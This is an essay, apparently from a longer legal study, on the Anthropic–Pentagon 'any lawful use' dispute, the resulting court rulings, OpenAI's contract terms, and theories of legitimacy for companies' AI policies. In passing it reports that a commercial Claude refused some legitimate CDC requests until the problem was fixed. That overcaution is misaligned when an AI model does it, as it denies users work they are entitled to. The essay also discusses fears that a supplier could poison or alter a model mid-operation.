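Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not anticipated what AI could do. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore have allowed some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

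Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, says the company's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call in real time to get one. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, if a commander has to call a supplier before acting, the supplier has something close to a veto, even if it offered these calls as a concession.

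On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The department's relations with Anthropic also suffered over the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, earlier that month. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the Maduro operation. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to this use of Claude.

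Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous to the military and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

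The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

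### The two supply chain statutes

Hegseth used two laws that let the department exclude a supplier whose products could compromise its computer systems. The laws' definitions of that risk differ by a few words, and the difference mattered a great deal in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on the department's own purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
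| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that reviews it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |

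Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) stated that it did not receive the department's written determination of 3 March until 19 March, ten days after suing.

### The California injunction and judgment

Lin, a judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation, but let the department lawfully switch to another AI supplier. By then, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, they told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. They also said the designation would not stop a contractor with a general licence from using Claude to write software for a military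 system. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

In her August judgment, Lin examined the department's evidence that Anthropic was a risk, which was mainly a four-page memo by Michael, although the department's regulations require an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach a model the department has installed. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department tests before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no contrary evidence.

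The department's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same. The only difference she could find was that the department had lost "trust" in Anthropic, which it attributed largely to the company's criticism in the press.

Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage by an adversary and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required safeguard. He had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any, such as ending the contract.

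Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds. The company had a right under the Fifth Amendment to see and answer the allegations before the government barred it from federal work. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing someone for speaking on a public issue. Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's words, and on a passage in Michael's memo that complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the orders.

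The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms silently. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had caused no concern for two years and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public. But Hegseth's ultimatum in February was about the contract, and the punishment came on the day of his deadline, after Amodei had refused. That sequence fits the government's account as well as it fits hers. The case that the government retaliated is much stronger for Trump's order, which covered agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator. Concern about using Claude on the battlefield was no obvious reason to stop other agencies from using it to summarise documents.

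The government's later conduct also helps Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasons for upholding the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. They did not issue a final ruling on whether the designation was lawful.

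At the hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that the department could ever be sure how Claude would behave. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the department in September, and Katsas wrote the opinion.

Section 4713 refers to "any person", so Katsas did not have to find that Anthropic was an adversary. The harder question was whether a restriction imposed openly could count as manipulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave the words their broad dictionary senses, in which to "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it. On that reading, a company that shapes its model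 to withhold a function can be a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic repeated that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that Anthropic influences each new version through training, and that the department could not rely forever on an old model "trapped in amber". This only partly answers the argument that had worked in California, because the department can test a new version before installing it. Whether testing is enough depends on how much it can reveal about a system its makers cannot fully explain. The department tests for the tasks it has in mind, and a model might behave differently in situations it did not test.

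The majority also found that any failure to give Anthropic early notice was harmless. The department sent its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's response and on 3 June refused to reverse its decision. On free speech, Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

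Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts. She thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

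Both readings have support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests that it wanted a wider law. But courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, and everything else in this list is an attack. The majority's reading also has the strange result that the secretary can choose which AI companies to exclude, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and so manipulate their products in this sense. He must still find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority did not require a thorough search for such a measure, and accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to studying each contractor's use of Claude.

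CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading. But the ruling gives the department strong leverage in negotiations, because a company that refuses a term can now lose business with the department's other contractors as well as its own contract.

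The two courts can read "supply chain risk" differently without contradicting each other, because they interpreted different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth was punishing speech, while Katsas saw a response to a refusal, even though Hegseth signed the decisions at issue in both cases on the same day.

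For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with most of the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

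### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the orders against Anthropic. It published extracts the next day and added further limits on surveillance on 2 March, after critics said the first version was too weak. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

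| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | A range of military and intelligence uses, with two fixed exclusions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
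| Technical safeguards | Anthropic cannot intervene once the department has installed the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and controls its safeguards, with security-cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It largely repeats the department's existing rules, which do not ban autonomous weapons. The main directive, from January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets senior officials approve new systems. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied even to weapons the department had approved.

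The difference is smaller on surveillance. OpenAI's revised terms prohibit the deliberate tracking of Americans with data bought from commercial brokers, which was one of Amodei's main worries. They also bar the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using the service unless the two sides amend the contract. Because the prohibition is limited to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, it may not cover information that agencies collect about Americans while pursuing someone else.

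OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 directive by date, but the sentence on weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires. If that phrase includes future policies, the department could relax the limit by rewriting its own directive. This would be dynamic incorporation in the government's favour, whereas California's SB 53 lets the developer amend the text that binds it. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right because OpenAI has not published the whole contract.

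OpenAI's stronger protection is its control of the software, which lets it run filters on the department's requests. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed such safeguards as "safety theater". The safeguards do not obviously fit the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. If the risk is that a supplier might withhold a function during an operation, a company that runs the model on a cloud service and controls its filters seems better placed to do that than one with no access. OpenAI's position is safer mainly because the department agreed to the arrangement.

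### How federal purchasing rules treat vendors' policies

Before this dispute, federal rules mostly favoured the supplier's standard terms. Agencies buy commercial software under the licences that companies normally offer the public, as long as those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. An agency can therefore accept a usage policy or decide that the policy does not meet its needs.

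Other laws keep some standard terms from binding the government. A federal agency generally cannot be held to a promise to pay a supplier's legal costs, like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, because Congress forbids agencies to take on open-ended debts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has a standard clause on suppliers' agreements that lets a company make minor revisions alone after signing but requires both sides' consent for changes that materially affect the government's rights. Ordinary customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have no such protection when the company rewrites its usage policy.

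In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to start asking for these policies. Its memorandum M-26-04 carries out an executive order against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. Under the memorandum, agencies must obtain at least a vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report problems. It treats the usage policy as information about the product, much like the EU AI Act, which makes such a policy part of a model's technical documentation. The memorandum does not direct agencies to accept or reject particular restrictions.

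Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gives it 180 days to add the "any lawful use" language to contracts. The two documents are compatible, since an official can read a vendor's policy to find the clauses to remove.

GSA proposed something similar for civilian agencies in a draft clause of 6 March, a week after Trump's order. The vendor would license its system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system would not be allowed to refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The clause would also override conflicting commercial terms. GSA extended the comment period into April after suppliers objected. The clause goes further than letting the government ignore the usage policy, because it also covers refusals that a company has trained into its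 model. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to separate safety features that keep the product working properly from those that reflect their own policy choices, although in a language model both often come from the same training.

### Who should set the limits on military use

The government's position is that elected officials decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money, but nobody elects Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical argument that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,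 the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and a similar delay in combat could get people killed.

This argument is a good reason for the department to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a weaker reason for a designation that also affects other companies' dealings with Anthropic. The argument also depends on "lawful" being a reliable limit, although the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful in secret programmes. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, mention in their filing the ACLU's role in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). The Supreme Court dismissed that challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

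Anthropic's position is that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. It did not claim a right to the department's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another company. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, because the developer has tested the model and knows how it fails. A manufacturer that doubts its product will work should be able to say so without being treated as a security threat.

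A company has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Like any business, it may still refuse on grounds of conscience, but its refusal matters more when only a few companies make the most capable models. If they all excluded the same use, they would in effect be setting national policy. That did not happen here. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, and OpenAI signed within days.

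The speed of that replacement supports a third position, that the limits belong in legislation. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief for Anthropic, has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or a company. Anthropic's exclusions bound only the department and its partners, and only while they used Claude. OpenAI and the department changed their surveillance terms within three days, in private talks, and the public learned of the change from OpenAI's website. An American whom the military watched in breach of either contract normally could not sue, because they would not be a party to it.

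A statute could bind the department whichever model it used, and Congress could require reports on compliance. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2026 that would restrict the department's use of AI for autonomous killing, domestic surveillance and launching nuclear weapons. But Congress may take years to agree on such rules, and until then a supplier's terms may be the only limit on a use that existing law allows. Congress might also decide to permit what Anthropic forbids. That would weaken the company's claim to be protecting the public from a gap in the law, but it could still believe that its model was not safe enough for those uses.

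## What the cases share, and the standards for judging them

Anthropic and the Pentagon at least negotiated over the text they disagreed about, but few of the people in the other six cases had that chance.

| Case | Document | Who relied on it | Route | Who was bound or burdened | Could they know or contest the rule? | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official requests (drill video, ICEBlock) | Platform and app store rules | Police, prosecutors, ministers | Officials asked the company to enforce its rule | Users and app makers | They could read most of the rules, but did not always learn of the request | The company |
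| *Heppner* | Anthropic's privacy policy | A federal judge | The court used the text to decide what a user could expect | A criminal defendant | He could read the policy and argue in court, but no court had yet ruled on its effect | Anthropic |
| *Raine* | OpenAI's Model Spec and usage policy | A dead user's parents, and OpenAI in its defence | Each side offers a text as evidence of fault | OpenAI, and possibly the family | Both can argue in court, but the parents never agreed to the terms | OpenAI |
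| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's threshold for calling the police | OpenAI's staff and, without knowing it, the police | The company's rule filled a gap in the law | The user and the people she might harm | They could not contest it, and even its wording is uncertain | OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks | The legislature and the attorney general | A statute makes the company follow its text | The developer | Yes, the developer wrote it | The developer, with published reasons |
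| EU AI Act | A provider's instructions, marketing and terms | EU legislators and national authorities | A statute attaches duties to the text | The provider, and customers who build on its system | Customers can read the terms and choose another supplier, but job applicants cannot | The provider |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The usage policy for Claude Gov | Anthropic | The state refused the text and used its powers as a buyer | The department, then Anthropic | Both negotiated, and Anthropic sued | Both sides, by agreement |

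### Holding a company to its text, and holding others to it

The cases differ most in who bears the consequences of the wording. When California penalises a developer for ignoring its safety framework, that developer wrote the framework, knows what it meant, and could have promised less. Heppner did not help write Anthropic's privacy policy, and the judge did not find that he had read it.

Under an old rule of contract law, courts read unclear terms against the party that drafted them, because that party could have been clearer. Neither Heppner's claim of privilege nor a suit under SB 53 is a contract dispute, but the same reasoning applies. Courts that followed it would read the ambiguous condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against OpenAI, and would give Heppner the benefit of Anthropic's promise not to train on most conversations. But so far OpenAI has kept its narrower reading,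 apparently without facing a case over it, and the judge in *Heppner* did not mention the promise.

The incentives differ too. A company that bears the consequences of breaking a promise has a reason to keep it, or to promise less next time. If the consequences fall on someone else, the company may never think about them. Anthropic presumably reserved the right to disclose conversations to protect itself, and it had no particular reason to consider how the clause might affect a defendant's privilege. The EU AI Act creates a worse incentive, because a supplier that forbids a high-risk use escapes duties and can leave its customer to meet them without help.

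*Raine* involves both kinds of reliance, since the parents cite the Model Spec against OpenAI and OpenAI cites its usage policy against their son. The Tumbler Ridge threshold is harder to place because it imposed no legal duty on anyone when OpenAI's staff applied it, but British Columbia now argues that OpenAI's public undertakings created one.

### Fuller's requirements for law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described an inept king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists one of them as failing to make the rules available "to the affected party". The eight corresponding requirements are that rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials should apply them as announced, which Fuller called congruence.

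These requirements concern the form of rules, so a cruel law can meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* mentions South Africa's apartheid laws as a common example. Fuller thought that even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law, but he did not persuade most of his critics.

Fuller also distinguished law from "managerial direction", the orders a superior gives to get their own work done. A good manager is clear and consistent too, but may set aside a general instruction when the work requires it without wronging the staff. A government that ignores its own announced rules wrongs the citizens who planned their lives around them. A model specification begins as managerial direction, but Fuller's requirements become relevant when a court or legislature uses it to decide what someone owes or may expect.

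The legal philosopher Waldron argues that Fuller's list needs a matching list of procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one version: a hearing before an impartial tribunal, representation by a lawyer, the chance to confront witnesses and make legal arguments, and reasons that respond to those arguments. The London drill case shows why both lists matter. Meta kept its two-signal test for veiled threats in internal guidance, which breaches Fuller's requirement of publicity. But publishing the test would not have helped the Instagram user much if Meta still concealed the police's role.

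### What gives a rule-maker the right to rule

A well-formed rule can still come from the wrong body. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) derives two tests of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy requires binding decisions to come from the authentic preferences of the community they bind. Output legitimacy requires them to serve that community's common interest. A government meets the output test by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot solve, and by accepting limits, such as constitutional rights and independent courts, that stop majorities from abusing their power.

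Both tests assume that the people who make a decision are roughly the people who live with it. Scharpf worried that economic integration was breaking this link. In his example, Germany's central bank set interest rates that could put people out of work in France, where nobody had a say in them. The Tumbler Ridge threshold has the same problem, because executives in San Francisco made a decision that mattered greatly to a town in British Columbia. A further problem is that they did not answer to voters in either place.

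Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third test called throughput. This is the quality of the process between input and output, including whether it works, whether decision-makers are accountable, and whether outsiders can see it and take part. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for low participation, and high participation for bad results. In her view, a good process is unlikely to persuade the public to accept either problem, but a corrupt or biased process discredits everything else. This fits the drill case well, since the suspicion that police were singling out young Black men would taint the removals even if they prevented some violence.

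Scharpf and Schmidt had elected governments and the European Union in mind. Companies are perhaps closer to institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders and have no electorate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) discuss these institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* and define legitimacy as the right to rule. A legitimate institution is justified in making rules, and people have a reason to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, whether or not they like each one.

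They think requiring global democracy is unrealistic and requiring perfect justice is self-defeating. An institution should instead meet three conditions as far as it can. It must not persist in serious injustices such as human rights violations. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. And it must have integrity, meaning its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states.

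Outsiders can seldom check these conditions directly. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to justify their controversial policies in public and to let outsiders challenge the standards used to judge the institutions, including who does the judging. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors. If an institution persistently withholds the information that critics need, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate. On that view, Meta weakened its claim to legitimacy by declining to give the Oversight Board its data on police requests, and OpenAI did the same by promising transparency about police referrals without giving any figures.

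In their essay, they also warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution must do something just because it has the means and nobody else is doing it. OpenAI was the only body that had read Van Rootselaar's conversations, but that alone does not establish a duty to warn. OpenAI's critics still have to explain why the duty should be OpenAI's and how far it should extend.

### From platforms to AI models

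Scholars applied such ideas to social networks before chatbots existed. In *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) used interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderated posts. She found that the companies had written rules, trained staff to apply them, and regularly revised the rules under outside pressure. She concluded that these companies were best understood as systems of governance between the state and the speaker.

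Klonick was fairly hopeful about the companies. They wanted to keep their users, so they had a reason to respect users' expectations, and they had often resisted governments' requests to remove material. Among the cases here, Anthropic refused a government's demand, but Apple removed ICEBlock on the day the attorney general asked. Even in Klonick's account, users have little direct power. They can leave, or try to enlist the press, lobby groups or the government.

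One of her suggestions was that platforms could register as public benefit corporations, whose charters add a public purpose to the pursuit of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted that form, but it has done little for their users because under Delaware law only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose.

*Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor 2016) compares the terms of service of 15 large social media platforms with rule-of-law values, including consent, clarity, stability and fair enforcement. All 15 gave the company broad discretion and let it change the terms unilaterally, and only about half required it to tell users about changes. Suzor uses the values to identify what users give up, so that one can ask whether they really agreed to it. He does not want to impose all of the values on every platform, and he accepts that a platform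 has a legitimate interest in choosing its members.

Suzor also describes an experiment with input legitimacy. In 2009 Facebook promised its users a binding vote on changes to its terms if more than 30 percent of active users took part. In 2012, 668,872 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed a set of changes. Facebook had more than a billion registered users by then, so a binding result would have needed about 300 million votes. Facebook made the changes and dropped the voting system.

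AI companies add a difficulty that Klonick and Suzor did not have to consider. A social network's moderators decide whether a particular post breaks a rule, and a user can ask someone to review that decision. An AI company trains much of its specification into the model, which applies it in every conversation. If Claude refuses a request, there may be no separate decision to appeal, and even Anthropic may be unable to explain exactly why Claude refused.

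In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) sees this opacity as one of two faults in private documents like Claude's constitution. Written principles make a developer's aims more open but do not explain individual decisions. The other fault is that the public had no part in writing them. Abiri wants citizens to help draft the principles for private systems as well as the government's own, though he does not work out the institutions in detail. His standard is more demanding than that of Buchanan and Keohane, who would accept an undemocratic rule-maker if it did enough good and answered its critics.

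The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about power: what people do with it, how they exercise it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Even when power is used well and fairly, the wrong people may hold it. Lazar argues that the members of a community must be able to tell whether those who hold power over them do so legitimately. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, as well as to the person a decision affects. OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister was an explanation of this kind, but it came after the shooting and left out when the company had changed its criteria.

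### *Heppner* and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The standards lead to the same judgment of the drill case, if we set aside any violence the removals may have prevented. The judgments differ much more for *Heppner* and the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework.

Anthropic's privacy policy meets several of Fuller's requirements. The company published it, applied the same text to all its consumers, and kept old versions online. But no court had said that such a policy could affect a legal privilege, so Heppner could not have planned around the judge's rule. Every judge-made rule has this defect the first time a court applies it. The policy was also unstable, since Anthropic reversed its default on training the year Heppner made his documents. It also failed Fuller's test of congruence, which requires officials to apply rules as written, because the judge did not apply the policy's promise about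 training.

Heppner nonetheless received almost everything on the procedural list. He had lawyers, an independent judge, a chance to argue and written reasons. Few people in the other cases had as many of these protections.

The ruling gets a mixed result on Scharpf's tests. Neither Anthropic's users nor the public helped write the policy, but the ruling has a democratic basis because Congress has authorised federal judges to develop the law of privilege. Whether it produces good results depends on what lawyers and clients do next. If clients stop discussing their cases candidly through ordinary software, the rule will undermine the purpose of the privilege. By Schmidt's reasoning, the fairness of Heppner's hearing would not make up for that harm.

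OpenAI's framework has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The text is public, and SB 53 is mainly meant to ensure congruence between what a developer announces and what it does. The ambiguous wording was a failure of clarity, but Fuller wanted clarity mainly to protect people who have to obey a rule that someone else wrote, and OpenAI wrote this rule itself. The ambiguity hurt outsiders who had relied on the framework to learn what OpenAI would do. The frameworks also lack generality because each binds only one company, so two developers with equally dangerous models can owe different safeguards.

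California's elected legislature passed SB 53, so the duty to follow a framework has good input legitimacy. The thresholds inside the framework have none, which Abiri would consider the central defect. Buchanan and Keohane could approve of the duty to justify changes publicly. They would be less satisfied with the rest of the process, because the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI but could not compel an answer, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

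The standards diverge most on a weak safety framework that its developer follows perfectly. Such a framework would meet Fuller's standard and Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition, but it would fail Scharpf's output test if the public were no safer. Notice and a hearing matter most to someone like Heppner, who had no say in the policy's text and suffered because of it. A developer always has notice of its own rules, so the harder questions about a safety framework are whether it requires enough and whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

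### Private delegation and changing texts

American constitutional law limits the state's power to let private parties make rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, with the agreement of most miners' representatives, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Producers who disagreed had to follow the limits their competitors set. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because those given the power often had interests that conflicted with the interests of those they bound.

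By contrast, the court upheld a private body's role in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects charges from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit makes the financial projections used to set the charges. Most of the decision concerned how much power Congress may give the FCC, but the court also held, by six votes to three, that an agency may use a private body's advice if the agency keeps the power to decide. The FCC chooses the nonprofit's board, forbids the nonprofit to make policy, and can revise the projections before approving them.

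SB 53 differs from both arrangements. No California official approves a developer's framework, so the developer is not a subordinate adviser like the FCC's nonprofit. The objection in *Carter* was that some companies set rules for others, but under SB 53 a developer writes rules only for itself.

The EU AI Act comes closer to *Carter* in its effects, because a supplier's ban on high-risk uses can change what its customer must do. American doctrine does not apply in the EU, but the EU's Court of Justice has restricted the delegation of discretionary powers to outside bodies since *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The comparison with coal is also imperfect, because a software firm can choose a supplier whose terms suit it, while a dissenting coal producer could escape the majority's rules only by leaving the industry.

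Laws often attach consequences to private decisions without handing over any lawmaking power. Someone who ignores a landowner's "no entry" sign may commit trespass, but nobody regards the landowner as a legislator. By contrast, MySpace's terms in *Drew* covered almost anything a user might say or do on the site, and under the prosecutors' theory a breach could mean prison. An arrangement more closely resembles a delegation of lawmaking power when the private party has a wider choice and the public consequence is heavier.

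The problem grows when the text can change. US federal agencies often give legal force to private technical standards, such as fire codes, but they may incorporate only the edition they have approved and must adopt any later edition separately. This keeps the lawmaker in control but can leave the rules outdated, which would be a serious drawback for AI companies' policies because they change so often.

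SB 53 uses dynamic incorporation, binding a developer to whatever its framework currently contains. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar technique in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which concerned a proposed ordinance tying firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. The court saw a built-in safeguard, because Los Angeles had no more reason to overpay its firefighters than Alhambra did. That safeguard is much weaker under SB 53, because a developer gains from a framework that is easy to meet, so California cannot rely on the developer's incentives to keep the rules strict. This probably doesn't make SB 53 invalid, because the legislature chose the subjects a framework must cover and the developer binds only itself.

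The danger is different when one party can rewrite a text that binds another. Anthropic's business customers at least get notice when it rewrites its Usage Policy, and they can stop buying. If a court or a statute makes the same policy binding on a third party, that party has neither protection.

### Whether these are just contracts and product descriptions

A sceptic could say that discussing legitimacy makes ordinary business documents seem more important than they are. Anthropic and OpenAI sell a service, and their policies describe it and set the conditions of sale. Courts have long used such documents as evidence, and nobody asks whether Wal-Mart's cleaning manual has input legitimacy. Customers who dislike the terms can leave, which Suzor reports is also the usual legal answer to complaints about platforms.

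Public-law duties would also have drawbacks. A company would ban fewer spammers if it had to hold a hearing for each one, and Klonick worries that badly designed legislation would weaken platforms' reasons to moderate well. Calling a product document a "constitution" may even help the company, by giving the document a dignity it hasn't earned through any public process. *Faux ami*, an article about "digital constitutionalism", questions whether the idea is coherent.

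Much of the sceptic's argument is right about the documents themselves. A company needs no democratic mandate to decide what it will sell. But the argument does not cover the officials who rely on the documents. A judge decided what Anthropic's privacy policy meant for Heppner's privilege, and the police asked Meta to apply its rule on veiled threats. Public law already binds judges and police, including when they rely on a company's policy.

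The claim that customers can leave is stronger for some rules than for others. Leaving worked for the Pentagon, which signed with OpenAI within hours of excluding Anthropic. It could also work for a business that wants to do something its supplier forbids, since Klyman found that usage policies vary widely. Leaving is much less useful when every company has the same term. Nearly all the contracts that Newman and Sawicki surveyed let the provider change the terms unilaterally, so a user who left over that clause would almost certainly find it in the next contract.

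Market concentration makes this worse. If only a few companies offer the most capable models, a term they share is hard to avoid, and a customer who needs such a model has little bargaining power. The maker of an iPhone app is in a similar position, because if Apple refuses the app, it can't reach new iPhone users, whatever other stores decide. Leaving also doesn't undo what has already happened. If Heppner had deleted his account the day after his arrest, prosecutors would still have had the documents.

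The argument fails for people who were never customers. A job applicant cannot change the supplier of an employer's screening tool, and an American whose movements the military tracks has no contract to cancel. The families in Tumbler Ridge could not have chosen a chatbot company with a lower threshold for calling the police.

Strangers have always lived with the effects of other people's products and business decisions, but public rules that the business did not write, such as negligence law or safety statutes, usually protect them. Contracts do not bind strangers, so anyone who regards these policies as merely contracts should be especially reluctant to let them settle the rights of people who never signed them.

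## How such rules can be written and reviewed

If courts and officials rely on companies' policies, it matters whether two careful readers would apply a policy the same way. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly with language models as the readers.

### Whether readers agree on what the rules require

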